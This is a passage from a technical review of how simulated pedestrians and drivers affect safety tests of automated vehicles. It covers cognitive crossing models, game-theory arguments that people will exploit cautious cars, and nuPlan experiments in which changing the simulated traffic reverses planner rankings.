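Without noisy vision or looming aversion, the simulated pedestrian crossed at once in every gap of 2.3 seconds or more. Noisy vision made it more likely to cross in front of faster cars, and looming aversion made it set off sooner when a car was going to stop farther back. The version with both reproduced all the effects of time to arrival, speed and stopping distance. It did almost as well when a single pair of settings was used for all 20 people, with an average error of 0.36 seconds.

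Earlier researchers had described pedestrians' greater willingness to cross in front of faster cars as a bias. Wang's team argue that it may be the best response to noisy eyesight. They suggest that estimates of TTA vary more for slower cars, but admit that they cannot fully account for the effect. It is puzzling because at equal TTA a faster car is farther away, where distance is harder to judge. Looming aversion also weakens the case that limits explain the errors, because it is a preference that the modellers added. Without it, the simulated pedestrian ignored how far back the car would stop.

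### A simulated pedestrian for whole crossings

The 2024 model covers only the moment when a pedestrian sets off. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) deals with the limits on walking itself. In September 2026, Wang, Ebel and colleagues published a model of the whole crossing that runs in CARLA. The simulated pedestrian receives noisy readings of the two nearest approaching cars in each lane, up to 70 metres away, and a Kalman filter estimates each car's position, speed and acceleration. Every 0.3 seconds the pedestrian chooses to stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. A change of action takes effect after an average delay of 0.35 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds.

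The program learned by trial and error, with these rewards:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Progress across the road | up to +5 |
| Each second that passes | −0.2 |
| Choosing to step back | −0.1 |
| Choosing to run | −0.5 |
| Coming within 3 metres of a car | −3 |
| Being hit | −120 |

The simulated pedestrian trained in a town with 35 to 45 vehicles, which had target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h and did not give way to pedestrians. After training, it reproduced ten patterns from earlier research, including hesitation, impatience and retreat, although nobody had programmed them individually. Across 6,000 crossings, each step from light to medium to heavy traffic multiplied the odds of hesitating by 11.7, of retreating by 2.8 and of crossing lane by lane by 2.3. The odds of running were multiplied by only 1.1, which could be due to chance.

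The pedestrian got across in 82.3% of 10,000 further crossings, was still waiting after a minute in 10.2% and was hit in 7.5%. CARLA's built-in walker, which follows simple rules, was hit in 23.3% of 2,000 crossings. On a map not used in training, cars hit the new pedestrian in 9.5% of crossings, and in 8.2% after some extra training.

The new pedestrian is clearly better than the built-in walker, but it is still far from human. A person who crossed four roads a day and was hit 7.5% of the time would be hit about every three days. The rate is probably this high partly because the simulated drivers do not brake for pedestrians, whereas real drivers often do.

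The rewards may also contribute. Each second of waiting loses the pedestrian 0.2 points, while being hit leaves it 160 points worse off than crossing safely. The simulated pedestrian therefore gains on average by accepting an extra risk of less than 1 in 800 to save one second. The training method also gives later rewards slightly less weight, which further favours haste. Few real people would take such a risk to save a second. The frequency of dangerous errors thus depends partly on how many points the designers deduct for being hit, much as it depended on *β* in the noise-rational model.

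### Parameters, near misses and other people

Critics can fairly object that these models have many settings, some of which correspond only loosely to the human limits they represent. Wang, Ebel and colleagues set the angular noise to 0.1. If the unit is radians, as the underlying formula suggests, a single reading of a car 30 metres away would typically be wrong by about 20 metres. The filter reduces this error by combining many readings, but 0.1 radians is nearly 6 degrees, and healthy eyes can detect far smaller differences in angle. Noise this large may be compensating for causes of hesitation that the model leaves out. If so, the model could produce the right amount of caution in ordinary traffic but the wrong amount in fog or at dusk, when people see less well.

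The human data behind the models are also less varied than the number of papers suggests. The same 20 people in headsets provided data to fit the first drift diffusion model and the 2024 model, and to check the 2026 one. The 60 people in the COMMOTIONS test include the 40 from the second drift diffusion study. All the cars were virtual, so nobody could get hurt. The experiments add up to fewer than 10,000 encounters, so an error that people make once in 100,000 crossings would probably not occur in them. The models have therefore had little testing against real near misses, although predicting rare errors is supposed to be their main advantage over recordings.

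These models also omit much of what happens between people in a street. Wang, Dogar and colleagues, who used COMMOTIONS to test and tune the car in their zebra-crossing study, note that it leaves out groups, cultural norms and eye contact. The 2026 model does not cover groups, traffic lights or people who cross away from a crosswalk. It models eyesight only simply and does not account for the possibility that a van is hiding a car. When its designers retrained it in lighter, slower traffic where drivers yielded more, the simulated pedestrian hesitated and retreated less and walked more directly. The behaviour can therefore adapt to local traffic, but the researchers invented the local conditions and did not compare the result with people from any particular place.

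Markkula and colleagues think models realistic enough for general testing are "not within easy reach", and that models built from explicit psychological mechanisms are approaching their limits. They suggest using the measured regularities to check learned traffic agents instead. A tester could present a learned pedestrian with two cars that have the same TTA but different speeds, or have a car stop 4 and then 8 metres away, and see whether the pedestrian responds as people do. The Sim Agents Challenge does not test this directly.

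### How accurate the model needs to be

A defender of this view can reply that no model has to reproduce everything people do. Markkula and Dogar propose that a model should be most accurate about the aspects of behaviour that most affect whether an encounter is safe, efficient and satisfactory to the person. For example, a robot needs a good model of how arms move if it hands someone a plate, but not if it helps to make tea while the person handles objects in their own way.

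Proponents of this view suggest asking how far each aspect of human behaviour could be simplified before encounters in traffic turned out differently. When one car follows another, the details of eyesight and decision-making may hardly matter, provided that simulated drivers brake late or hard as often as real ones do. Merging requires a more detailed model, because drivers signal their intentions and expect others to respond. Researchers can test such guesses by removing one part of a model at a time. Mistakes in a model are most serious when they lead a car to act in a way that requires a person to do something impossible, such as jumping clear in a tenth of a second.

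How accurate the pedestrian model must be at the kerb also depends on the car. Policy B can always stop before the crossing, so a test with a poor model of the people waiting there will get the delay wrong but won't miss a collision. Policy A hits anyone who steps into its path less than 1.1 seconds before it would arrive. A tester could slightly misjudge walking speeds or how long people hesitate and still reach the right verdict on Policy A, but the model has to be right about how often people step out that late. In the headset and walk-in experiments, the shortest gap anyone faced at the start was 2 seconds.

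## The view that people will learn to exploit a cautious vehicle

Policy B hits nobody in the test, but researchers who favour a *strategic model* think the test ends too early, because people notice what a car does and adjust to it. A policy therefore influences the behaviour it will face. Once pedestrians learn that Policy B always stops, they will no longer wait as patiently as the pedestrians in the test.

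People already adjust to how drivers behave. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where tourists hesitate and then dash, while residents, who know how local drivers respond, cross calmly. If software with one predictable habit replaced those drivers, both groups would have a new pattern of driving to learn.

### The crossing as a game of chicken

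Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). The paper compares a crossing to the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The payoffs below are invented and measured in seconds, with the pedestrian's first and the driver's second. Either one loses 5 seconds by giving way. A collision is as bad for the pedestrian as losing a million seconds (about 12 days), and a tenth as bad for the driver.

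| | Driver gives way | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −5 | −1,000,000, −100,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |

An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. This game has three. In the first, the pedestrian crosses and the driver gives way. In the second, the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going. In the third, both choose at random, with the pedestrian crossing in 1 of 20,000 encounters and the driver keeping going in 1 of 200,000. In nearly all encounters, they therefore wait for each other.

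The payoffs allow more than one equilibrium, and local custom can determine which one people end up in, because a pedestrian who expects drivers to keep going does best to wait. Millard-Ball writes that on most streets pedestrians give way even where they have priority, since they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. With the payoffs in the table, crossing is worthwhile only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below 1 in 200,000. If drivers fail to stop 1 time in 10,000, crossing carries an expected loss of 100 seconds, so the pedestrian waits.

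Now suppose she faces a car that she knows will always stop. She loses nothing by crossing and 5 seconds by waiting, so she crosses. Once she is in the road, the car must either lose 5 seconds or hit her, and its developers have ruled out hitting her. Only the first equilibrium remains, and the car loses 5 seconds every time. Millard-Ball adds that pedestrians gain from seeming unpredictable, because a risk-averse car will slow down for anyone who might step out.

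The argument assumes that the car stops reliably, which requires enough visibility and braking distance for its speed. Pedestrians must also be able to recognise the car as automated. Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, reports that Millard-Ball expects this condition not to hold at first, because automated cars will arrive gradually among human-driven ones. The argument also assumes that nobody punishes people for stepping out, since punishment would change the payoffs.

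If these assumptions hold, people will walk more freely and automated cars will be slower. Millard-Ball imagines children playing basketball in residential streets and gridlock in central Manhattan. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes a comparison of the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Some people might keep driving themselves to avoid the delay. Automated cars could also exploit one another by cutting in, since the other car would predictably brake.

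### Chicken played step by step

In the table, each side chooses once, but a real pedestrian and driver watch each other approach and can change their minds. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models this as *sequential chicken*. The pedestrian and driver move along crossing paths made of squares. On every turn, both simultaneously choose whether to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot steer, signal or stop completely, and each wants to get past the crossing point quickly without a collision.

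The game is solved backwards from the last choice. Suppose the two players are equally far from the point where they would meet, with three choices left before they reach it. If exactly one slows, the other goes first and the game ends. If both slow or both continue, they are still level and must choose again. If they are level after the last choice, they collide. A player loses 4 seconds each time they slow. A collision counts as a loss of 100 seconds, the figure Soni and Fox (2026) programmed into a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. This example simplifies the model, which tracks both players' exact positions.

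At the last choice, let *p* be the probability that the other player slows. A player who slows loses 4 + 100*p* seconds on average, because the two collide if both slow. A player who continues loses 100(1 − *p*) seconds on average. These losses are equal when *p* = 0.48, at 52 seconds each. A player who is still level after the second choice can therefore expect to lose another 52 seconds, and 52 replaces 100 in the calculation for that choice. The first choice is calculated the same way, using the expected loss from the second.

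| Choices left | Expected cost of staying level | Probability of slowing | Expected cost from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 s | 48% | 52 s |
| 2 | 52 s | 46% | 28 s |
| 3 | 28 s | 43% | 16 s |

With six choices left, the probability of slowing would be only 21%. Both players tend to hold their course when far apart and become more likely to slow as they approach, although the probability never quite reaches one half. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, explain that the best strategies are random because a player whose next move was certain could be exploited. They also note that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones, since they get closer to a collision each time both try to give way.

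In the three-choice game, the two players collide about 13% of the time, which is unrealistic for a street. The rate is this high because the penalty for a collision is so small and the players have so few chances to avoid one. With 20 choices and a collision penalty of a million seconds, each player's total expected loss is just under 5 seconds. The risk of a collision must then be below 5 in a million, since a higher risk would by itself produce a larger loss. The risk is still above zero, as in the original model.

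### What a car can threaten

In this game, a car that always slows loses 4 seconds to every pedestrian, and the pedestrians lose nothing. Fox's team argues that a small risk of collision prevents this, because a pedestrian has a reason to slow only if she might lose something by continuing. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this research, concludes that if a car can only yield or drive on, its programmers must give it a small probability of hitting someone, or it will freeze.

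The review calls this solution undesirable and unethical, and notes that a court might treat a death caused by a deliberate programming decision as premeditated. But mathematically, any penalty works if its size, multiplied by the probability that the car imposes it, exceeds the pedestrian's loss from waiting, so a collision isn't necessary. In the crossing game, where a pedestrian who waits loses 5 seconds, a penalty equivalent to a million seconds works at a probability of about 1 in 200,000. The car has to impose a 10-second penalty about half the time, and a penalty of less than 5 seconds never works.

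The review proposes using the discomfort people feel when something comes too close. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones, including a personal zone from 0.45 to 1.2 metres and a social zone from 1.2 to 3.6 metres. The review explains the social zone as the range in which a person has to trust the other party. If a vehicle is nearer, nobody can prevent a collision, and if it is farther, the person can get clear without help. For a vehicle moving at walking pace, the calculated zone matches Hall's to within 4%.

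This range is awkward to use at road speeds. The car in the earlier example needs 9.1 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If it is 1.8 metres wide, a pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s needs 1.5 seconds to get clear of it, and in that time it would travel 12.5 metres. She therefore depends on its brakes when it is between 9.1 and 12.5 metres away, a distance it covers in 0.4 seconds. A car that tried to unsettle her by braking late would have almost no room for error. The proposal suits slow delivery robots better, but even with them the discomfort may fade once people learn that the robot never touches anyone.

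Other suggestions include sounding a horn, spraying water and showing the offender on a screen. The review leaves open whether it would be legal to inflict even small harms like these on members of the public.

### Testing against people who adapt

In a *fixed human model*, the simulated people's habits do not depend on the policy under test. They can react within an encounter, for example by crossing when the car slows, but they do not learn from one encounter to the next that this car always slows. They will therefore never start to exploit the car's caution, however many encounters the tester runs.

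This can hide a danger as well as a delay. Suppose a car fails to stop once in every million times that someone steps out, and the limit for passing is one collision per 100 million encounters. In the recordings, people step out in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, so the predicted rate is one collision per billion encounters and the car passes. People then learn how reliable it is and step out every time. Their choice makes sense by the payoffs in the table, because the risk is equivalent to losing 1 second on average, while waiting takes 5 seconds. Although its software hasn't changed, the car now has one collision per million encounters, which is 100 times the limit.

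Policy A has a similar problem. It stopped with 16 metres to spare when pedestrians never accepted a gap under 3 seconds. Someone who knows how well it brakes can step out 1.2 seconds ahead of it, and it will stop with less than a metre to spare. If it then takes 0.2 seconds longer than usual to detect her, it hits her at about 12 km/h.

A strategic test therefore has to look for a policy and a human response that are each the best reply to the other. A tester could train simulated pedestrians to cross quickly and unhurt in front of a vehicle running the current policy, redesign the policy for those pedestrians, and repeat until neither changes. Unlike the pedestrians in adversarial tests, these are trained to avoid being hit.

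Machine-learning researchers have studied the same loop in general terms. *Performative Prediction* (2020) covers predictions that change what they predict, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to policies. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is still the best one under the conditions its use creates. The 2022 paper proves that a form of repeated retraining reaches such a policy if the environment responds smoothly enough to changes in the policy.

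Pedestrians may not respond smoothly to changes in a vehicle's policy, since a rumour that the new taxis always stop could change a whole neighbourhood's habits in a week. Without the assumption of a smooth response, there may be no stable policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, according to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In that case, each policy changes people's behaviour in a way that makes another policy better, and retraining keeps cycling between policies.

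Even a stable policy may perform poorly. Suppose developers begin with people who wait for 3-second gaps. Policy A is best, because it loses no time and hits nobody. People learn that the car brakes and start stepping out just ahead of it, so the developers switch to Policy B. People then walk out whenever they like. Policy B is still the safest response, so the developers keep it, and the car hardly moves. A car that let a few people cross and then edged forward might have taught the rest to wait. But retraining would never select that policy, because in each round developers judge policies by how pedestrians behave at the time. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for settling for stable policies instead of seeking the one that does best after people have responded.

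The tester still has to choose the payoffs, as with the rewards in the cognitive models. Simulated pedestrians who lose a tenth as much by being hit will accept ten times the risk. Perfectly strategic pedestrians also never misjudge a gap, so a test that used only them would leave out the errors that the cognitive models were built to capture.

### Do pedestrians reason like this?

Hardly anyone waiting to cross a road decides by reasoning backwards from the possible outcomes of a game. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested the assumption that people do, using 32 pairs of drivers and pedestrians in linked simulators. They compared models that predict who goes first from the car's time to arrival, the waiting time and, in some versions, who has priority. Two of the models assumed that people choose at random with the probabilities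 given by the game's equilibrium, and both predicted poorly.

The best model assumed that people build up a preference over many small steps, weighing each option by what the other person seems likely to do. Compared with the simplest equilibrium model, it cut the typical prediction error by 70% at zebra crossings and 67% elsewhere. Part of that gain came from better payoffs, but it also clearly beat an equilibrium model with the same payoffs. The second-best model was an ordinary statistical formula that did not include a second player.

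This is good evidence against using equilibrium probabilities, such as the 43% in the three-choice game, to predict what people will do. It is much weaker evidence against Millard-Ball's argument, which depends only on people noticing that the car stops and acting on it. The winning model also assumes that people respond to what they expect the other side to do.

A standard rule of thumb puts the chance that the next attempt will fail after *n* straight successes at 1 in *n* + 2. By that rule, a pedestrian would have to see the car stop about 200,000 times before stepping out was worth the risk in the table. Nobody will see that many stops, so widespread exploitation would have to come from the car's reputation, from copying others or from overconfidence. Overconfidence is the most worrying, because people who trust a car after a dozen stops will also trust one that doesn't stop reliably.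 Field trials and experiments give some idea of what people do. In one experiment, described in *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) put people in front of a virtual car that played sequential chicken.

### Whose delay counts, and who sets the payoffs

"Exploit" is a loaded word for crossing the road, because pedestrians already have priority at a zebra crossing in Britain and a car that always yields there is obeying the rules. Millard-Ball thinks planners could welcome the change by creating streets designed for walking and having cars drop people off at the edge of the centre. TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study* presents the study in a similarly positive way.

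In the crossing game, moving from one equilibrium to the other only shifts 5 seconds of delay from the pedestrian to the driver. If ten people cross together, they save 50 seconds in total and the driver loses 5. If one person stops a bus with 40 passengers, the passengers lose 200 seconds in total to save that person 5. So a strategic model can predict how much delay a policy will cause, but someone still has to decide whether that delay should count as a failure. It is harder to argue that the extra collisions are a benefit in the example of the car that fails once in a million times.

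Governments and designers can also keep traffic moving by making it harder or riskier for pedestrians to step in front of cautious vehicles, though this would leave people on foot worse off. Millard-Ball mentions fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. If stepping out saves 5 seconds and the chance of being caught is 1 in 2,000, a fine cancels the gain when people dislike it as much as losing 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the law could make pedestrians liable for most collisions.

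A cheaper option for manufacturers is to make automated cars look like any others. Yvkoff cites Volvo's plan to leave the cars in a pilot project unmarked. If human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 10,000 and automated cars always stop, a pedestrian who cannot tell them apart should let cars pass before crossing unless at least about 95% of cars are automated. The disguise works only while there are enough bad drivers for pedestrians to fear, and it also deprives careful pedestrians of useful information.

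A strategic test result therefore applies to a car in a particular place, with its laws, fences and mix of traffic. A car could pass in a city that fines jaywalkers and fail after the city abolishes the fine.

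## How far the verdict moves when only the human model changes

In the invented example, Policy A passes with patient pedestrians and fails with impulsive ones. In real tests, the choice of human model would matter little if each car got the same verdict with every reasonable model. Researchers can check this by running the same driving software twice and changing only the simulated people. Three teams published such experiments in 2025 and 2026, one with simulated pedestrians and two with simulated drivers.

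### Two pedestrians and two cars

Wang, Dogar and colleagues tested two driving programs, CARLA's own rule-based controller and Autoware, at their zebra crossing. They tested each program with two kinds of simulated pedestrian, CARLA's built-in rule-based walker and the cognitive model COMMOTIONS. The team ran each of the four pairings through 20 encounters at each of the four starting TTAs, for 320 encounters in all.

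Neither car collided with a COMMOTIONS pedestrian, but the built-in walker was in several collisions, mostly when the car started 10 to 14 seconds away. When the car started 6 seconds away, CARLA's controller braked harder than 2.5 m/s² in over 80% of encounters with the built-in walker. With COMMOTIONS pedestrians, it braked that hard in under 20% of encounters, however many seconds away the car started. A tester who allowed no collisions would have passed both cars with COMMOTIONS but failed at least one with the built-in walker.

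COMMOTIONS pedestrians behaved more like people than the built-in walker did. They crossed first in about 10% of encounters at 6 seconds and nearly 100% at 18 seconds, while the built-in walker showed no clear trend. But a clean record with realistic pedestrians doesn't prove that a car drives well. CARLA's controller can't yield and can only make an emergency stop when someone is already close. At 6 seconds, about 90% of the COMMOTIONS pedestrians let the car go first, even at a zebra crossing, so their caution probably accounts for much of the car's clean record. Pedestrians who expected cars to stop there would be a harder test.

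The samples are also small. Even if 3.7% of encounters ended in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 80 encounters. The 20 COMMOTIONS encounters at each TTA came from only five simulated individuals, who each crossed four times. CARLA can place its walker only at preset points, so the two kinds of pedestrian did not always start from the same spot, which may explain some of the difference between them.

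### One braking distance, three sets of pedestrians

The team then examined how the human model affects the way engineers set up a car. They varied the distance at which CARLA's controller begins an emergency stop, from 4 to 25 metres.

They first created 100 COMMOTIONS individuals and searched for the starting TTA that gave each one the lowest PET with the unadjusted car. Only eight ever had a PET below 1.5 seconds, mostly when the car started 6 to 10 seconds away. Even these eight were safe in some runs, because the model's perception and decisions vary between runs.

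The researchers used the eight risky encounters as one tuning set and made two more sets of eight for comparison, both with random starting TTAs. One contained random COMMOTIONS individuals, and the other used the adversarial jaywalker. For each set, they chose the braking distance that lost the least time while meeting the study's PET and braking limits in every encounter. They then tested the chosen distances on the 100 COMMOTIONS individuals, each at their riskiest TTA.

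| Pedestrians used for tuning | Lowest PET | Encounters with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default setting) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Adversarial jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

With a PET limit of 1.5 seconds, the settings tuned on risky human-like pedestrians and on the jaywalker pass, while the default setting and the one tuned on random human-like pedestrians fail. Realistic behaviour alone therefore did not produce a safe setting. Only 8% of the individuals were risky even at their worst TTA, so a random sample of eight probably contained few encounters that required earlier braking. If the tester also applied the braking limit to every encounter, as the researchers did during tuning, all four settings would fail.

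Wang, Dogar and colleagues conclude that the jaywalker's exaggerated behaviour made the car too cautious. The car lost five times as much time as the one tuned on risky human-like pedestrians, but the amounts are tiny. A taxi that met 200 pedestrians a day would lose 50 seconds instead of 10. The extra sudden braking is a more serious problem, because it is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for anyone following closely.

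The comparison also favours the settings tuned on COMMOTIONS, because the final test used COMMOTIONS pedestrians. The 100 test encounters include the eight risky ones used for tuning. The default car had broken the PET limit only with those eight pedestrians, so a setting that kept the car within the limit for them was very likely to pass. The jaywalker setting passed without being tuned on any of these pedestrians.

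The researchers do not report the reverse test, in which the settings tuned on COMMOTIONS are run against jaywalkers. Those settings would probably fail it. The search produced a much larger braking distance for the jaywalker even though this added time, which suggests that shorter distances had broken one of the limits.

### Thirteen planners in two kinds of traffic

Larger experiments have changed the simulated drivers in nuPlan, a simulator that Karnchanachari and colleagues built. These experiments test *planners*, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-based IDM drivers with SMART, a learned autoregressive model, and compared 13 planners plus a replay of the human driver's recorded path.

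NuPlan scores each 15-second scene from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2), multiplied by factors that can fall to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or hardly moves. A car that does everything right except get too close to another vehicle scores 11/16 of the maximum, or 69. On the 280-scene hard set, a planner's average would fall by 5 points if 14 scenes went from a perfect score to zero.

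In 1,090 ordinary scenes, 12 of the 13 planners scored 2 to 8 points lower in learned traffic than in rule-based traffic, and one scored the same. On the hard set, 11 planners scored lower, by up to 8 points. A change of this size could easily determine whether a planner passes. With an invented pass mark of 75 on the hard set, four planners would pass in rule-based traffic, but only CaRL would pass in learned traffic. CaRL, which learned to drive by trial and error in simulation, scored 85 in rule-based traffic and 82 in learned traffic.

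The ranking changed much less. On the hard set, two pairs of planners swapped places and a three-way tie for second place broke up. The distortion of rankings that Hagedorn and colleagues attribute to rule-based traffic is small on these two sets.

They also report that planners trained to imitate human drivers lost more than rule-based ones in ordinary scenes (5.2 points against 2.0) but less in hard scenes (2.8 against 4.5). This is weak evidence about rule-based planning in general, because there were only two rule-based planners and their results differed widely on the hard set, where one lost 7 points and the other lost 2.

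The changes were much larger when the car had to change lanes in dense traffic. These scenes come from interPlan, a set of tests made by adding vehicles to recorded scenes. The table shows average scores for some of the planners at the highest density.

| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 74 | 42 |
| DTPP | 73 | 24 |
| CaRL | 66 | 29 |
| IDM planner | 63 | 53 |
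| PDM-Closed | 62 | 46 |
| GC-PGP | 61 | 0 |
| PlanCNN | 61 | 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 16 | 27 |

The best planner in learned traffic steers the tested car with the IDM, which only follows its lane and the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed, a more elaborate rule-based planner that tied for second, cannot change lanes either. Their scores held up better partly because they did not attempt lane changes, which are difficult.

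Each figure covers only ten scenes, so a single scene can change it by up to 10 points. But the largest falls are too big to come from only one or two scenes. CaRL's score must have dropped in at least four of the ten, and a planner with a score of zero failed in all ten.

It is harder to say whether the planners or the simulated drivers were at fault. SMART learned from recordings without the added vehicles, so it is partly extrapolating in such dense traffic. If it makes less room for a merging car than real drivers do, the test underrates the planners. The researchers also had SMART always choose its most probable next move so that the results would be repeatable. Drivers are unlikely to look up from a phone too late at any given moment, so SMART's traffic would include hardly any who do.

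### How passive drivers reward pushy planners

Suppose the tested car cuts in 5 metres ahead of the driver from the earlier IDM example, with both cars moving at 10 m/s. The IDM driver ignores the tested car until it enters the lane. The desired gap of 17 metres is more than three times the actual gap, so the equation gives a deceleration of 10.8 m/s². That is about as hard as a good car can brake on a dry road. The driver starts braking at once, because the equation has no reaction time.

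The tested car gains plenty of room and loses no progress. Its comfort score does not fall when the car behind brakes, because the score covers only the tested car's own passengers. A real driver might speed up to close the gap, and the tested car would then have to give up the lane change or risk a collision. Developers who choose planners by their scores in rule-based traffic will therefore tend to favour planners that push into gaps.

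The individual scores support this account. When Hagedorn and colleagues switched to learned traffic, the planners' scores fell most for time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions, all of which depend on how other drivers respond. Their scores for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit changed comparatively little.

Passive drivers can also make a planner look worse than it is. When the IDM planner drives among IDM drivers, neither responds to a vehicle in the next lane until it suddenly appears in front. With SMART drivers, which react to everyone nearby, the same planner scored 9 points higher in lane-change scenes and 12 points higher in busy pick-up areas.

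Changing the simulated drivers can alter the result even of a test that involves pedestrians. In scenes where the car waits at a pedestrian crossing, 11 of the 13 planners scored lower when a learned model controlled the other vehicles, one by 14 points. The researchers describe replacing only the simulated vehicles, so the pedestrians probably behaved the same in both versions.

### Opposite results from two learned simulators

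Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) also replaced nuPlan's rule-based drivers with learned ones in *nuPlan-R*, but they used a diffusion model. They tested eight planners on the same hard set as Hagedorn's team, which had also tested most of those planners.

The two teams got similar results with rule-based traffic. On the hard set, Diffusion Planner, which imitates recorded drivers, scored 68 in one experiment and 68.8 in the other, while PDM-Closed scored 76 and 75.2. With SMART drivers, Diffusion Planner fell to 63 and PDM-Closed stayed well ahead at 74. With Peng's drivers, Diffusion Planner rose to 75.7 and overtook PDM-Closed, which fell to 67.3. A developer choosing between the two planners would therefore reach opposite conclusions from two simulators that were both meant to be more realistic than the IDM.

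The scoring is one possible cause. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) point out that some benchmarks reward a planner for driving like the recorded human, even when another path is just as good. They tested their planner in 150 scenes from Waymo's recordings. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, it was on average 0.04 percentage points worse than a replay of the human driver, but it was 10.1 points worse on two rules that measure closeness to the recorded path.

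They suggest that this bias partly explains the changes in both nuPlan experiments. The bias may affect individual planners, but both teams used nuPlan's standard score, so it cannot explain why they got opposite results. The replayed human follows the recorded path exactly in any traffic, so it never loses points for leaving it. Its score on the hard set still fell from 69 to 64 with SMART drivers and rose from 68.8 to 85.9 with Peng's.

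Diffusion Planner and Peng's simulated drivers are both diffusion models, but that can't be the main cause of Diffusion Planner's gain. PlanTF, an imitation planner of a different type, gained even more, rising from 60.3 to 73.4. The shared model type may still help a little, since two programs of the same type might move in similar ways and so interact unusually well.

A better explanation is that Peng's traffic stays close to the recordings. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), the paper on *Diffusion Planner*, gives log-replay scores for many of the same planners, and *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more. The next table compares these scores with the results from the two experiments, all for the hard set and rounded to whole points.

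| Planner | Log replay | Rule-based drivers | SMART drivers | Peng's drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 86 | 69 | 64 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 65 | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66 | 76 | 72 | 67 |
| IDM planner | 56 | 62 | 55 | 57 |
| PlanTF | 70 | 60 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76 | 69 | 63 | 76 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 43 | 41 | 46 |

Every score with Peng's drivers is within 4 points of the same planner's log-replay score. Diffusion Planner also leads PDM-Closed by 11 points in log replay, where nobody reacts to the tested car. A developer can therefore learn little from the change of ranking in Peng's experiment about how well the planners interact with other drivers.

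This result is unsurprising given the simulator's design. Peng's program controls only the vehicles that interact most strongly with the tested car, chosen by distance, relative speed and direction. The rest replay their recorded paths. SMART controls the simulated vehicles more generally, so after 15 seconds the traffic can look quite different from the recording.

A human driver's recorded path is safe as long as everyone else moves as they did in the recording. *WorldOcc* (2026) describes a scene in which the replayed human car gets through the recorded traffic but collides when simulated drivers replace the recorded ones, whether they behave normally or adversarially.

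Traffic that follows the recordings also helps planners trained to imitate people, because the other cars' movements contain hints about what the human driver did. *SimNet* (2021) reports an early example, a learned planner that would not set off at a green light if the cars around it were standing still. In log replay, those cars moved off as recorded and could prompt the planner to follow. In reactive simulation, they stayed still and the planner kept waiting, which is how the researchers discovered the fault.

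*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results. In ordinary scenes, its planner beat Diffusion Planner by 1.7 points in log replay and by 7.9 points in rule-based traffic.

The choice of scenes also weakens the case that Diffusion Planner is better than PDM-Closed. The hard set contains the 20 scenes of each type, out of 100 tried, on which PDM-Closed scored lowest. On a random set of scenes with Peng's drivers, PDM-Closed still led by 90.6 to 88.5. How the hard set was chosen doesn't explain why the two teams disagree, since both used the same one.

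### Which simulated drivers are more realistic?

Simulated drivers should stay close to the recordings when the tested car does what the human driver did. Peng's traffic gives the replayed human almost the same score as log replay does. The score of 64 with SMART drivers suggests that they often get in the way of a path that was safe in reality. But if the tested car does something new, drivers who stick to their recorded behaviour react too little.

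Peng and colleagues checked the realism of their traffic by comparing its times to collision and typical paths with those in the recordings. Log replay would match the recordings perfectly on these measures, even though its traffic doesn't react to the tested car. They used Diffusion Planner as the tested car in this check, so it also gives little evidence of how their simulated drivers respond to other kinds of planner.

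The evidence for SMART has a similar weakness. Over 8 seconds, its vehicles were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 metres for the IDM. It also got a higher realism score in the Waymo Sim Agents Challenge, but that score hardly measures reactions to unfamiliar driving. Hagedorn and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on SMART being closer to real traffic than the IDM.

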